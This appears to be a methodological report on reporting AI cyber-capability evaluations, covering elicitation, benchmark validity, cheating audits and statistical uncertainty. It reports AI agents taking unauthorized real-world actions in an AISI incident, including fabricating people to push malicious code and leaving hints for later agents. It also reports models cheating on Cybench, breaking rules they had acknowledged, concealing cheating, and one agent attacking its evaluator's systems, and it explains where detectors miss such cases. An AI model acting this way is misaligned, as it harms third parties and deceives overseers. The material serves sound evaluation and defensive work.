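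The researchers worry mainly about companies that rely on an agent to work unsupervised. Attackers can often tolerate an unreliable tool, so a cyber report does not need all twelve of the researchers' reliability measures. But their experiments with wording also matter for elicitation. If rephrasing an instruction turns a failure into a success, the original score was too low, and a tester who used only one wording would have missed this. Another commenter, The Box Commons (2026), pointed out that people without technical training increasingly depend on these results, for example in insurance underwriting and certification.

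As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2, so authors who rely on it should cite it as the January 2026 draft. They should also name the practices they followed, because a bare statement that a test "follows NIST" would be hard to check. CAISI had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). In late November it released a different draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much these systems add to what people can do. That draft is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

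### The international network's rules for tuning

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have gone further than NIST's draft on elicitation. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which completed its first guidance in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is for outside testers who run existing benchmarks.

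Its most concrete advice, taken from AISI's protocol for elicitation, is to divide the tasks into three sets that do not overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 tasks, on which testers try things by hand and read what the model does;
- a tuning set of typically 70 to 80 percent, on which they compare prompts, tools and settings;
- a final set of typically 20 to 30 percent, which they do not look at until the tuning is over and which alone supplies the reported score.

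Testers who tune and score on the same tasks may pick a lucky configuration and mistake it for a good one. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good prompts once each on the same 20 tasks, and the model has an even chance of solving any task with any prompt. The standard deviation of each score is √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.2 tasks, and the best of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt will therefore score around 67 percent, although its true rate is 50 percent, and its advantage will disappear on new tasks. The network counts tuning and scoring on the same tasks among the most common and most damaging mistakes in elicitation. The pipeline that Riegler and colleagues revised against their nine flaws is an extreme case.

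Cyber tests are often too small for this division. In a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, a tester might use 3 for exploring, 28 for tuning and 9 for the final score, so each scored task would be worth 11 percentage points. The network concedes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. A cyber range can't be divided, since its steps depend on one another. It is probably best to tune on older ranges and keep the new one for scoring. If the testers tuned on the range itself, a success still proves that the model could complete it with that preparation, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on another computer network.

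The network also wants testers to keep a record of the settings they tried, those they discarded, and why they chose the final ones. This is more revealing than a list of final settings. Two reports may describe an identical prompt, which one team arrived at after fifty trials and the other wrote in ten minutes. For the model itself, the network asks testers to document four things that readers of cyber reports often have to guess:

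- the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts;
- the provider that ran the model, because some save money by lowering numerical precision or shortening the text that the model can take in;
- whether safeguards were on or off, the reason for that choice, and any jailbreaks the testers tried;
- the number of attempts at each task.

The item about providers matters for models whose weights anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, because a badly configured server can degrade the model's performance and lead a tester to publish a score that is too low. The network suggests comparing early results with the developer's own figures and investigating any large discrepancy. It also asks testers to report cases in which the model remarks that it is being tested, because such a model may behave differently in real use. It calls preregistration best practice without qualification,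 which goes further than the Frontier Model Forum does.

The main weakness of the network's guidance for cyber reports is that it excludes tests of agents, which include most of the important cyber tests, such as capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. The network notes that many of its practices apply to these tests anyway. For scaffolds, isolated test environments and the reliability of agents, it refers readers to NIST's draft, an example protocol by the research organization METR, the Princeton group's work, and a paper on building rigorous agent benchmarks. Because of this exclusion, the guidance mentions the budget only briefly and refers readers to AISI's findings. An author could follow the guidance exactly and still leave out the token limit and the list of tools, which are among the first things a reader of a cyber report needs.

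### The same conditions or the best conditions

Testers disagree about whether to test every model under the same conditions or adapt the conditions to each model. Fixed conditions make scores easier to compare, let outsiders repeat the test and leave a developer less room to favor its own product. The objection is that no set of conditions is neutral, because a prompt or tool format that suits one model may hinder another. The tester may then mistake a poor fit for a lack of skill. Attackers also will not limit themselves to the tester's standard settings.

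The network treats scoring outputs separately from generating them. Testers should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. To learn what a model is capable of, they should find the conditions under which it performs best.

The rule about scoring works well for cyber tests. In the experiment by Riegler and colleagues, the same model with the same tools found two flaws or none, depending only on what counted as finding one. Ranges have the same problem, though less obviously. If one tester gives credit for a step that the model bypasses by an unplanned route and another does not, the average number of steps measures different things in their reports.

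The rule about generation is harder to apply. In an invented example, two models attempt a range of 32 steps. With a plain scaffold and 10 million tokens, model A completes 14 steps on average and model B completes 11. The testers then spend a week adapting the scaffold to each model and raise the limit to 100 million tokens. A now completes 17 steps and B completes 24. A company that wants to add one of the models to an existing product, with modest running costs, has good reason to prefer A. An official deciding which model needs stronger precautions should worry more about B. Both rankings are correct, and the network was right that they can differ.

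But a single published report will reach both the company and the official. The network's answer assumes one goal for each test, and a system card has many readers with different goals. It also leaves open which side of the line the budget and the number of attempts belong on. Both affect what the model produces, but the number of attempts can also be part of the scoring rule, as in "solved at least once in ten attempts". In a cyber report, it is better to treat both as the imagined attacker's resources and derive them from the threat model, since a criminal gang with a few thousand dollars and a state agency with months to spend call for different limits.

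ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that AISI kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens for its long-running estimate of how fast cyber abilities grow, so that results would remain comparable. AISI knew that this limit held the models back, and it allowed 50 or 100 million tokens for harder tasks. Other testers can do the same on a smaller scale by publishing one run under common settings and one under the best settings they could find. The common run lets readers compare models, and the tuned run supports claims about thresholds. If testers can afford only one run and the report is supposed to show that a model is not dangerous, they should choose the tuned run.

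One problem with tuned results is that the tuning effort may be unequal. A developer may spend two months on prompts for its own model and an afternoon on prompts for a competitor's, then publish both results as each model's best. Readers can't detect this from the final settings. Reporting the staff time and the number of configurations tried for each model would at least show the imbalance.

### Shared software and changes in test conditions

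Some of these differences disappear when testers build on the same software. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* introduced a free package for building cyber tests of agents. Each test is described in two configuration files, one for the task and one for the machines and networks it needs. Another team can use these files to set up the same environment without rewriting the code. AISI also encourages test writers to verify that a solution exists, and recommends a standard layout for the files. The package runs on Inspect, AISI's general testing software, which AISI says other government institutions and the research organization Apollo Research also use.

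This covers the environment and much of the record-keeping, but not elicitation. The files don't show which checkpoint a developer supplied, whether its filters were really off, or how many prompts the testers tried first. The package also lets authors easily produce variants of a test with other prompts or tools, so two scores on "the same" Inspect Cyber test may come from different variants. A report should therefore name the variant and the version.

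Conditions may also change for reasons unrelated to measurement. In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it usually did in such tests. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic. The investigation, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

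AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs its tests, and could resume most of its testing. Range results from before and after these changes may not be comparable, even for the same model on the same range.

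Agents had used the open internet to download tools, so an agent without that access may now fail at a step it would once have completed. Live monitoring may stop a run before it finishes, and the tester then has to decide whether to count it as a failure or exclude it from the total. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), for example, reports that the models succeeded "in every completed run", so it would help to know how many runs were incomplete and why. Open access could also inflate the older scores. During the July tests, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them, so those runs were not independent attempts.

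Fewer tools and fewer leaked hints would both lower scores. A new model that scores higher under the tighter limits is therefore probably more capable than its predecessor, but one that scores lower may be just as capable. Testers can measure the effect of the limits by rerunning an older model under them. If that model used to complete 20 steps on average and now completes 17, the limits account for a drop of roughly three steps, which the tester can report beside the new results.

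The author should state the intended test conditions and how the testers confirmed them, for instance from network logs. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had run capture-the-flag tests of OpenAI's models that were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had let the models reach the public internet. An author relying on the test plan would have reported "no internet" in good faith.

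### A disclosure block, filled in

Most of this information can fit in a short block near the score. In the invented example below, an outside firm has tested a model called M-2 on 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and the developer's cut-off is again half of the tasks.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate M-2's ceiling, with a second run under common settings for comparison |
| Model | M-2, checkpoint of September 3, 2026, on the developer's own servers at full precision |
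| Safeguards | Filters and monitors off; refusal training still active; no jailbreaks |
| Scaffold | A single loop with a command shell, a Python interpreter, a decompiler and automatic summaries of earlier work |
| Security work outside the model | A standard port scanner; no ready-made exploits, no hints |
| Internet | Access only to a fixed store of software packages; network logs show no other traffic |
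| Reasoning effort | Highest setting |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per attempt; no limit on turns or time |
| Attempts | 5 per task |
| Division of tasks | 3 for exploring, 28 for tuning, 9 for the final score; random assignment before tuning |
| Tuning effort | 60 hours of staff time; 14 prompts and 3 sets of tools; a separate planning step dropped because it used more tokens without more successes |
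| Scoring | Success means submitting the correct flag; average over all 45 final attempts |
| Tuned result | 18 successes within 10 million tokens, 23 within 50 million |
| Result under common settings | 12 successes (standard prompt, shell only, 2.5 million tokens) |
| How the 22 tuned failures ended | 9 at the token limit, 2 in refusals, 11 when the model gave up or submitted a wrong flag |

M-2 succeeds in 27 percent of its attempts under common settings, far below the cut-off, and in 51 percent after tuning, just above it. With only nine tasks in the final set, a margin of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. But the results in the block also suggest that the true ceiling may be higher. The success rate was still rising between 10 and 50 million tokens, from 40 to 51 percent, and 11 attempts ended at the token limit or in a refusal. If all 11 had succeeded, the rate would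 have been 34 out of 45, or 76 percent.

The block is less than a page long, and the developer could fill it in from records it needs to keep anyway. The developer might withhold the wording of its best prompts from the public version, because they could help an attacker, and still publish how many prompts it tried. Readers of the block can see that the developer has no good basis for saying that M-2 falls below the cut-off. They might well have believed that claim if the developer had published only the 27 percent.

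## Checking that a counted success is a real one

The invented model M-2 succeeded in 23 of its 45 tuned attempts, just above the developer's cut-off of half. In that test, a success means only that the model submitted the correct flag. It may have obtained the flag by hacking the target, but it may also have copied it from a website or read it in a file the testers left accessible. If M-2 obtained even one of the 23 flags without hacking the target, it solved at most 22 of 45, and the developer should have reached the opposite verdict. Testers can guard against such errors by checking the test before they use it and the transcripts afterwards.

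### Two conditions for a valid test

For the first check, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It applies to benchmarks in which a model has to work through several steps or run commands, which includes nearly all serious cyber tests. Two of its three parts cover conditions that a test must meet, and the third covers what the benchmark's authors report.

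The first condition, task validity, is that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. The second, outcome validity, is that the grader records a pass if and only if the agent has solved the task. Each condition can fail in two ways. An unskilled agent can solve a web-hacking task if the administrator page opens without a password, and even a skilled agent will fail if the task's server never starts. A poorly written grader may pass an attack that did nothing, or fail one that worked in a way the grader's author had not thought of.

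Zhu and colleagues collected benchmarks that eight large AI developers had cited for their models between January 2024 and March 2025, and added some that had won awards at academic conferences. They studied 17 widely used agentic benchmarks from this collection and drew on published accounts of the benchmarks' flaws, advice from software testing and their own experience. They then scored ten of the 17, giving one point for each applicable checklist item that a benchmark met. Seven of the ten had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

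A flaw in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, let an agent that did nothing pass 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o passed. Some customers in the test ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged.

The items that matter most for cyber tests are these, with their numbers in the checklist:

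- The agent has no access to the flag, the reference solution or the grader's files except through the intended attack (T.5). The early pipeline by Riegler and colleagues that read the flaws' names in code comments would have failed this item.
- Testers clear away everything left over from earlier attempts (T.4), and the environment stays fixed after release (T.6).
- Someone has verified that each task can be solved (T.8), ideally with a program that solves it automatically (T.9).
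- Testers investigate odd results in trial runs (T.10). If agents fail only the easy tasks, those tasks may be broken, and if they solve only the hard ones, they may have found a shortcut.
- The task description states the format of the flag (O.h.1), and the flag is too complex to guess (O.h.2).
- If the grader inspects the state of the attacked system, it accepts every state that a real success could produce (O.g.1), also looks for changes elsewhere (O.g.2), and requires a change too complex to come about trivially (O.g.3).
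- If a language model does the grading, testers have evidence that it agrees with human graders (O.c.1), and they have designed it to resist manipulation by the agent (O.c.2).

The items on system state apply most directly to exploit-development tasks and cyber ranges, which may have no flag to submit and several routes to the same goal.

### The reporting items and Cybench's score

Zhu and colleagues accept that benchmark developers cannot always avoid flaws, so the third part of the checklist covers what developers should disclose. The table gives all 13 items in shortened form, with the result for Cybench, the only cyber benchmark among the ten.

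| Item | What the benchmark's authors should do | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| R.1 | Release at least part of the benchmark openly | Met |
| R.2 | Release the software that runs and scores it | Met |
| R.3 | Guard against contamination, for example with a private set of tasks | Missed |
| R.4 | Keep updating the tasks, or plan to | Missed |
| R.5 | Explain how the thing measured relates to the ability of interest | Met |
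| R.6 | State whether the test is of a model or of a whole agent | Met |
| R.7 | Describe how they prevented, found and corrected flaws | Met |
| R.8 | Discuss how unavoidable flaws could affect results | Met |
| R.9 | Estimate the size of that effect | Met |
| R.10 | Report statistical significance, for example confidence intervals | Missed |
| R.11 | Advise readers how to interpret results despite the flaws | Met |
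| R.12 | Report a baseline without AI, such as human experts | Met |
| R.13 | Report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing | Missed |

Cybench scored 100 for task validity, 100 for outcome validity and 69.2 for reporting (9 of 13 items). Its average of 89.7 is the second highest of the ten benchmarks in the score table on the project's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

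The lack of a trivial agent matters little here, since an agent that does nothing will not submit a flag. The two items on contamination and updates are more serious, because Cybench's tasks come from past public competitions and contestants have posted solutions to many of them online.

The reporting score of 69.2 may also be too high. The assessors awarded items R.8, R.9 and R.11 because they had found no unavoidable flaws for Cybench to discuss. If they had counted the public solutions as such a flaw and found no discussion of it, the score would have been 6 of 13, or 46.2. Andy Zhang and Percy Liang co-wrote both the checklist and Cybench. An assessment by outsiders would be stronger evidence, though the overlap doesn't make the scores wrong.

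Another weakness of the totals is that every item within a part counts equally. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, keeps its test files in a password-protected archive, but an agent can overwrite the files without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that replaced them with a trivial check would score 100 percent without doing any of the work. SWE-Lancer missed two of the ten task validity items because of this flaw, so it still got 80 for that part and 61.3 overall, slightly more than SWE-bench Verified, in which they found no such flaw. An author who cites a benchmark's total should therefore list the items it missed and say whether each one could let an agent pass without doing the work.

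### How CVE-Bench was repaired

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in real web applications. Some of the researchers who built it also wrote the checklist and used it to look for mistakes in their own work. The two most important mistakes they found concerned the grader.

CVE-Bench's grader had a flaw in how it scored time-based SQL injection, an attack on a database whose answers the attacker cannot see. The attacker adds a condition to a query that makes the database wait, say, five seconds if a guess about its contents is correct, then works out the contents piece by piece by timing the replies. The grader recorded a success whenever the wait command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log. But when two conditions are joined by AND and the first is false, the database doesn't evaluate the second. An agent could therefore put SLEEP in a part of the query that never ran,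 extract nothing, and pass. A new rule requires the agent to extract data from a particular column.

The other mistake concerned attacks in which the agent must trick the web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server. In trial runs, an agent based on GPT-4o kept succeeding at a task that should have been hard because it required building a malicious web server. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that the agent had contacted the forbidden server itself over a shared network. They changed the forbidden server to accept traffic only from the application.

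The first repair affected nine tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5 percentage points. The second affected three tasks and lowered them by up to 10 points. The checklist paper reports a 33-point reduction in overestimation, which is evidently the first figure, rounded. That maximum probably applies only to the affected tasks, because CVE-Bench has 40 tasks and changes to nine of them could move the overall score by at most 22.5 points. Subtracting 33 points from an old overall score would therefore overcorrect it.

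The new version also fixes smaller flaws. On two tasks, the grader had counted a failed login as a success. On another, the agent could open the administrator's page without credentials. The new version also generates secrets at the start of each run instead of hardcoding them, in case the old ones were in training data. Scores from the old and new versions are therefore not comparable. A report that applies the checklist should quote the items' wording, because the paper and the later post cite different item numbers for the same two flaws.

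### How often models cheat on a well-designed test

The checklist's scores apply to a test's design, not to a particular run. Cybench got full marks for keeping the agent away from the container that holds the answer, but a tester who connects the agent to the internet gives it another way to find it.

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode measured cheating by 22 models from seven developers on the 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. The models had a command shell, Python, and tools for searching the web and fetching pages. Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the model to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to look for the flag or a solution online or in the test's own files. The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and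 threatened automatic failure.

This produced 22 × 23 × 3 = 1,518 transcripts, and the researchers audited all of them. They excluded 23 transcripts from the analysis because one model had ended most of its attempts under the standard prompt without doing anything. They counted it as cheating when an agent searched the web for a published solution or flag, or probed its own test machine for the flag or grading files. They did not count looking up a general hacking technique.

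| Prompt | Attempts | Passes | Passes without signs of cheating | Attempts with signs of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 506 | 210 (41.5%) | 132 (26.1%) | 33.0% |
| Standard | 483 | 204 (42.2%) | 174 (36.0%) | 18.6% |
| Severe | 506 | 185 (36.6%) | 174 (34.4%) | 8.5% |

Under the baseline prompt, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1 percent) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Kouremetis and colleagues want evaluators to report the solve rate, which is the share of tasks passed without signs of cheating, beside the ordinary pass rate. This is a good proposal and takes little extra work once someone has read the transcripts.

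The researchers go too far, though, when they attribute the whole gap between 41.5 and 26.1 percent to cheating, as if the models could have solved only 26.1 percent of the tasks honestly. An attempt counts as cheated if the transcript contains a sign of cheating, even if the model could have solved the task without it. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks under the baseline prompt, 8 of them cleanly, and the researchers describe its score as inflated 2.4 times. But it passed 20 tasks under the standard prompt, all cleanly, so its original 19 was close to what it could do honestly. GPT-5.4, the most extreme case in the paper, went from 2 clean passes to 9. The clean solve rate under the baseline prompt, 26.1 percent, is therefore a lower bound on ability, and the 36.0 percent under the standard prompt is probably a better estimate for the group. Comparisons between individual models are less reliable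 because each model attempted each task only once per prompt. The researchers estimate that two runs of one model could differ by about four tasks in 23 by chance.

Telling a model not to cheat takes little effort and clearly helps, but it does not stop all cheating. Even under the severe prompt, eight models produced 11 cheated passes in total. Attempts that involved forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, while attempts that involved probing the test machine rose slightly, from 15 to 20. In seven cases, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. In a shorter version of the paper, Kouremetis (2026) wrote that the instructions backfired on four models, but the full paper describes the small increases as indistinguishable from noise.

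### Why published cheating rates differ

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that the agent succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3 percent of CAISI's own Cybench logs. This figure is not directly comparable with Dreadnode's 37.1 percent, because CAISI divided the cheated successes by all logs, while the Dreadnode team divided them by passes only. As a share of all baseline attempts, Dreadnode's figure is 78 / 506, or 15.4 percent, which is still about fifty times CAISI's.

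Instructions could account for much of the rest. Under the severe prompt, cheated passes made up 11 of 506 attempts, or 2.2 percent, so changing the prompt alone cut the rate by a factor of seven. Kouremetis and colleagues suspect that other testers' standard prompts already discouraged cheating, which would have lowered those testers' figures.

The tools differed too. CAISI's agents had to use their coding tools to reach the internet, while Dreadnode's had a ready-made search function, which makes looking up an answer the obvious thing to try. The models were also from different periods. CAISI's four cases came from GPT-5 and o3, but its total also includes logs from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, that never succeeded this way, and including them lowers the average.

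Finally, CAISI counted a case only if the agent had solved the task by using an online solution, while Dreadnode counted any search that contained the name of the competition, whether or not it found anything useful. Apart from the prompt, neither team varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

Government institutes define cheating differently. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. AISI's use of the word doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it was built, whether or not this breaks an explicit rule. On an internal test that CAISI calls CVE-Bench, agents succeeded in 4.8 percent of logs by crashing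 the server with a generic flood of requests or similar attack, instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Such successes distort the score even if no rule forbade the attacks. A report on capability needs CAISI's definition because its readers want to know what the score means, while AISI's is more useful to readers who want to know whether a model stays within its instructions.

GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating varied widely with the test conditions. Under Dreadnode's three prompts, the model tried to cheat on 56.5, 30.4 and 8.7 percent of tasks. In AISI's tests, it did so in 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A report that gives a cheating rate should state the definition of cheating, the denominator, the tools and the exact instruction about cheating.

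### What to look for in the transcripts

Developers seldom report in system cards whether anyone checked that counted successes were real. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the system cards or technical reports of the seven developers whose models they tested. Four of them evaluated cyber abilities, but none of the four reported auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated attempts from the programming scores in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 but reported no such check for cyber. AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes.

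The fullest official guidance on how to do this is a paper by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR, Princeton and other organizations. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend that evaluators:

1. decide what they want to learn from the logs;
2. put the logs in a searchable database, with details of the model, the task and the score;
3. read some transcripts by hand;
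4. turn the general question into specific signs that someone could look for;
5. build a scanner, which is a program or a prompted language model that searches for those signs;
6. compare the scanner's findings with human labels;
7. use the results, for instance to repair a task or to test a hypothesis.

For the third step, they suggest reading both passes and failures, runs that hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Some of what evaluators find will mean that a score was too low:

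| Problem | Signs in the transcript | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Searches for the task by name; a flag in an unintended place; very quick success | Too high |
| Broken environment | "Command not found", missing packages, timeouts, cut-off tool output | Too low |
| Refusal | An open refusal; drifting to other work; declaring the task unsolvable | Too low |
| Awareness of being tested | Remarks about a "test" or "scenario" | Either way |

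The paper's worked example is about scores that were too low. The researchers ran Cybench with ten attempts at each of its 40 tasks, and the results were worse than expected. They read transcripts and found that the agent sometimes called a step too dangerous or stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" found only some of these cases, because models refuse in many ways. So they had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. Its labels matched 400 human labels 99 percent of the time. They also learned that some models give up by claiming a task can't be solved, and added this to the definition of an indirect refusal.

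Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks. When they removed those tasks, the share of tasks an agent solved in all five attempts, averaged across 13 agents, rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The benchmark had penalized agents that completed tasks correctly, and had also rewarded an agent that did nothing.

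Dubois and colleagues want evaluators to measure the scanner's precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it detects). If the category requires judgment, several people should label the same transcripts, and the evaluators should measure the labelers' agreement. Results should cover the whole set of transcripts, with single examples used only as illustration. CAISI also encourages evaluators to describe their review methods when they report results.

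Kirgis and colleagues add that evaluators should first compare how common a behavior is among passes and among failures. Under Dreadnode's baseline prompt, 167 attempts showed signs of cheating. Of these, 89 failed anyway, so they did not raise any score, though they are still evidence about the models' conduct.

### When the detector is wrong

Refusals are fairly easy to recognize. Cheating is harder to recognize because the same command can be cheating or legitimate depending on where the agent runs it. An agent that reads the flag file on its own machine is cheating, but reading it on the target may be the last step of a real attack.

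Dreadnode's audit first used a language model as a judge. The model did well on short transcripts but missed signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111, so the researchers added a program that searched for suspicious patterns, such as competition names in web searches. The program raised many false alarms, so the judge re-examined each disagreement, and a human reviewer resolved those that remained. The procedure was careful, but the team did not independently measure the judge's accuracy before the study, so the 37.1 percent figure comes without an estimated error rate.

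CAISI's tool gives several reviewer models the transcript and information about the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts cases with an average rating of at least 5. Raising the threshold to 7 could lower the count, so a report should state the threshold it used.

Even a good detector can mislead when cheating is rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents cheated in 20 of 1,000 transcripts. A scanner catches 90 percent of the cheating and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest transcripts:

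0.9 × 20 = 18 correct detections, and 0.05 × 980 = 49 false alarms.

An evaluator who published the scanner's count would report 67 cases, or 6.7 percent, more than three times the true rate. Only 27 percent of the flagged transcripts would contain cheating. People could remove the false alarms by reading all 67, but the two missed cases would remain among the 933 transcripts the scanner passed. A random sample of 100 of those would have only about a one-in-five chance of including either case. For this reason, AISI, which also uses an automated monitor, presents its cheating rates as lower bounds.

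Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to check a success. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their visible reasoning.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that transcript review does more than replace one unreliable test with another, because finding a specific behavior in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. They also argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than spending the same money on extra runs. For cyber tests that seems right, at least for the passes. In the M-2 case, a reviewer would have only 23 passes to read.

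### How to count a success that involved cheating

Whether a success by an unexpected route should count depends on whether the shortcut would exist in the attack that the threat model describes. Real attackers don't follow rules. One who found a published exploit for a hospital's server would use it, so an agent that can find and adapt such an exploit is dangerous. But a published solution to a competition puzzle works only on that puzzle.

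Some cheating is better evidence of ability than the intended solution would have been. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that it was impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed and did no damage. A grader would have recorded an ordinary failure, and someone reading the score would not have known about the attempt. Such behavior belongs in the report as a separate finding, because including it in the score would make the score harder to interpret.

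The tester has to choose how to score an ordinary copied flag. If M-2 copied one of its 23 flags, counting that attempt as a failure gives 22 / 45, or 48.9 percent. Leaving it out gives 22 / 44, which is exactly the developer's cut-off of 50 percent. Counting it as a failure means assuming that M-2 could not have solved the task honestly, an assumption that was plainly wrong for Claude Opus 4.8. Leaving it out overstates the ability of a model that looks up answers mainly when a task is too hard for it. Closing the loophole and rerunning every attempt at that task is better. If there is no time, the author can report the number of passes, the number that involved cheating, and the result under both scoring rules.

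## Reporting scores with their uncertainty

M-2's score is still uncertain after the tester removes copied flags. Whether the tester counts 22 or 23 successes, they come from 45 attempts at only nine tasks, and nine other tasks of the same kind could easily have put the model well above or below the cut-off. A confidence interval shows roughly how large this uncertainty is. The tester computes it from the results using a method that, if the test were repeated many times, would produce intervals containing the true success rate in a stated share of cases, usually 95 percent.

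### Few tasks and few attempts

Suppose a model attempts 40 capture-the-flag tasks once each and solves 20. A common choice for such counts is the Wilson interval, whose limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (0.5), n is the number of tasks (40), and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The interval runs from about 35 to 65 percent. With 160 tasks and the same share solved, it would still run from 42 to 58 percent.

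Cyber ranges give even smaller samples, often ten runs. If a model succeeds in all ten, the textbook formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) gives an interval of zero width, as if failure were impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula also fails in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary.

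If a model succeeds in all ten runs, the lower limit of its 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval is the true success rate that would give this result 2.5 percent of the time. Solving p¹⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 0.69, so the model's true rate could be as low as about 69 percent. The Wilson lower limit is 72 percent. The more cautious Clopper-Pearson limit seems preferable here, because *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that Wilson's coverage was worst, at 89 percent, with 11 trials and a true rate of 95 percent. A strong model run ten times on a cyber range is close to that case.

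Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs, which gives a lower confidence limit of 74 percent on its success rate. But AISI counted only completed runs. If two more runs had ended early and AISI had counted them as failures, the limit would have been 57 percent.

Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts, with Wilson intervals of 11 to 60 percent and 31 to 83 percent. If the checkpoints were equally good, nine successes would split at least this unevenly between them about 37 percent of the time by chance. The newer checkpoint's 3 successes in 10 attempts on the second range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of progress, because the earlier checkpoint had not completed that range.

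Journalists often rank models on small differences in score. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on AISI's hardest tasks, "higher than" Mythos Preview's 68.6 percent. Earlier the same month, AISI had put Mythos Preview at 73 percent on its expert-level tasks. Whatever the reason for the change, Mythos Preview's two scores differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between it and GPT-5.5.

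A total can also hide which tasks a model solved. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, only 8 of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so a model could fail all eight and still score 89 percent. Irregular splits GPT-6 Astra's results on its largest suite by difficulty: the model solved 63 percent of Easy challenges, 30 percent of Medium, 39 percent of Hard and none of the Elite ones. The overall figure, 86 of 226, would not have shown that the model solved no Elite challenges or that it did better on Hard than on Medium. The better result on Hard is a reason to doubt that the labels match what is difficult for a model. Splitting results leaves fewer tasks at each level, which makes each score less certain. For example, four successes on eight expert tasks give an interval of 22 to 78 percent.

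### One success in several tries

If a model succeeds in 10 percent of independent attempts at a task, it will fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰) and succeed at least once in ten attempts the other 65 percent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is usually called pass@k, so testers can report this model's score as 10 percent (pass@1) or 65 percent (pass@10).

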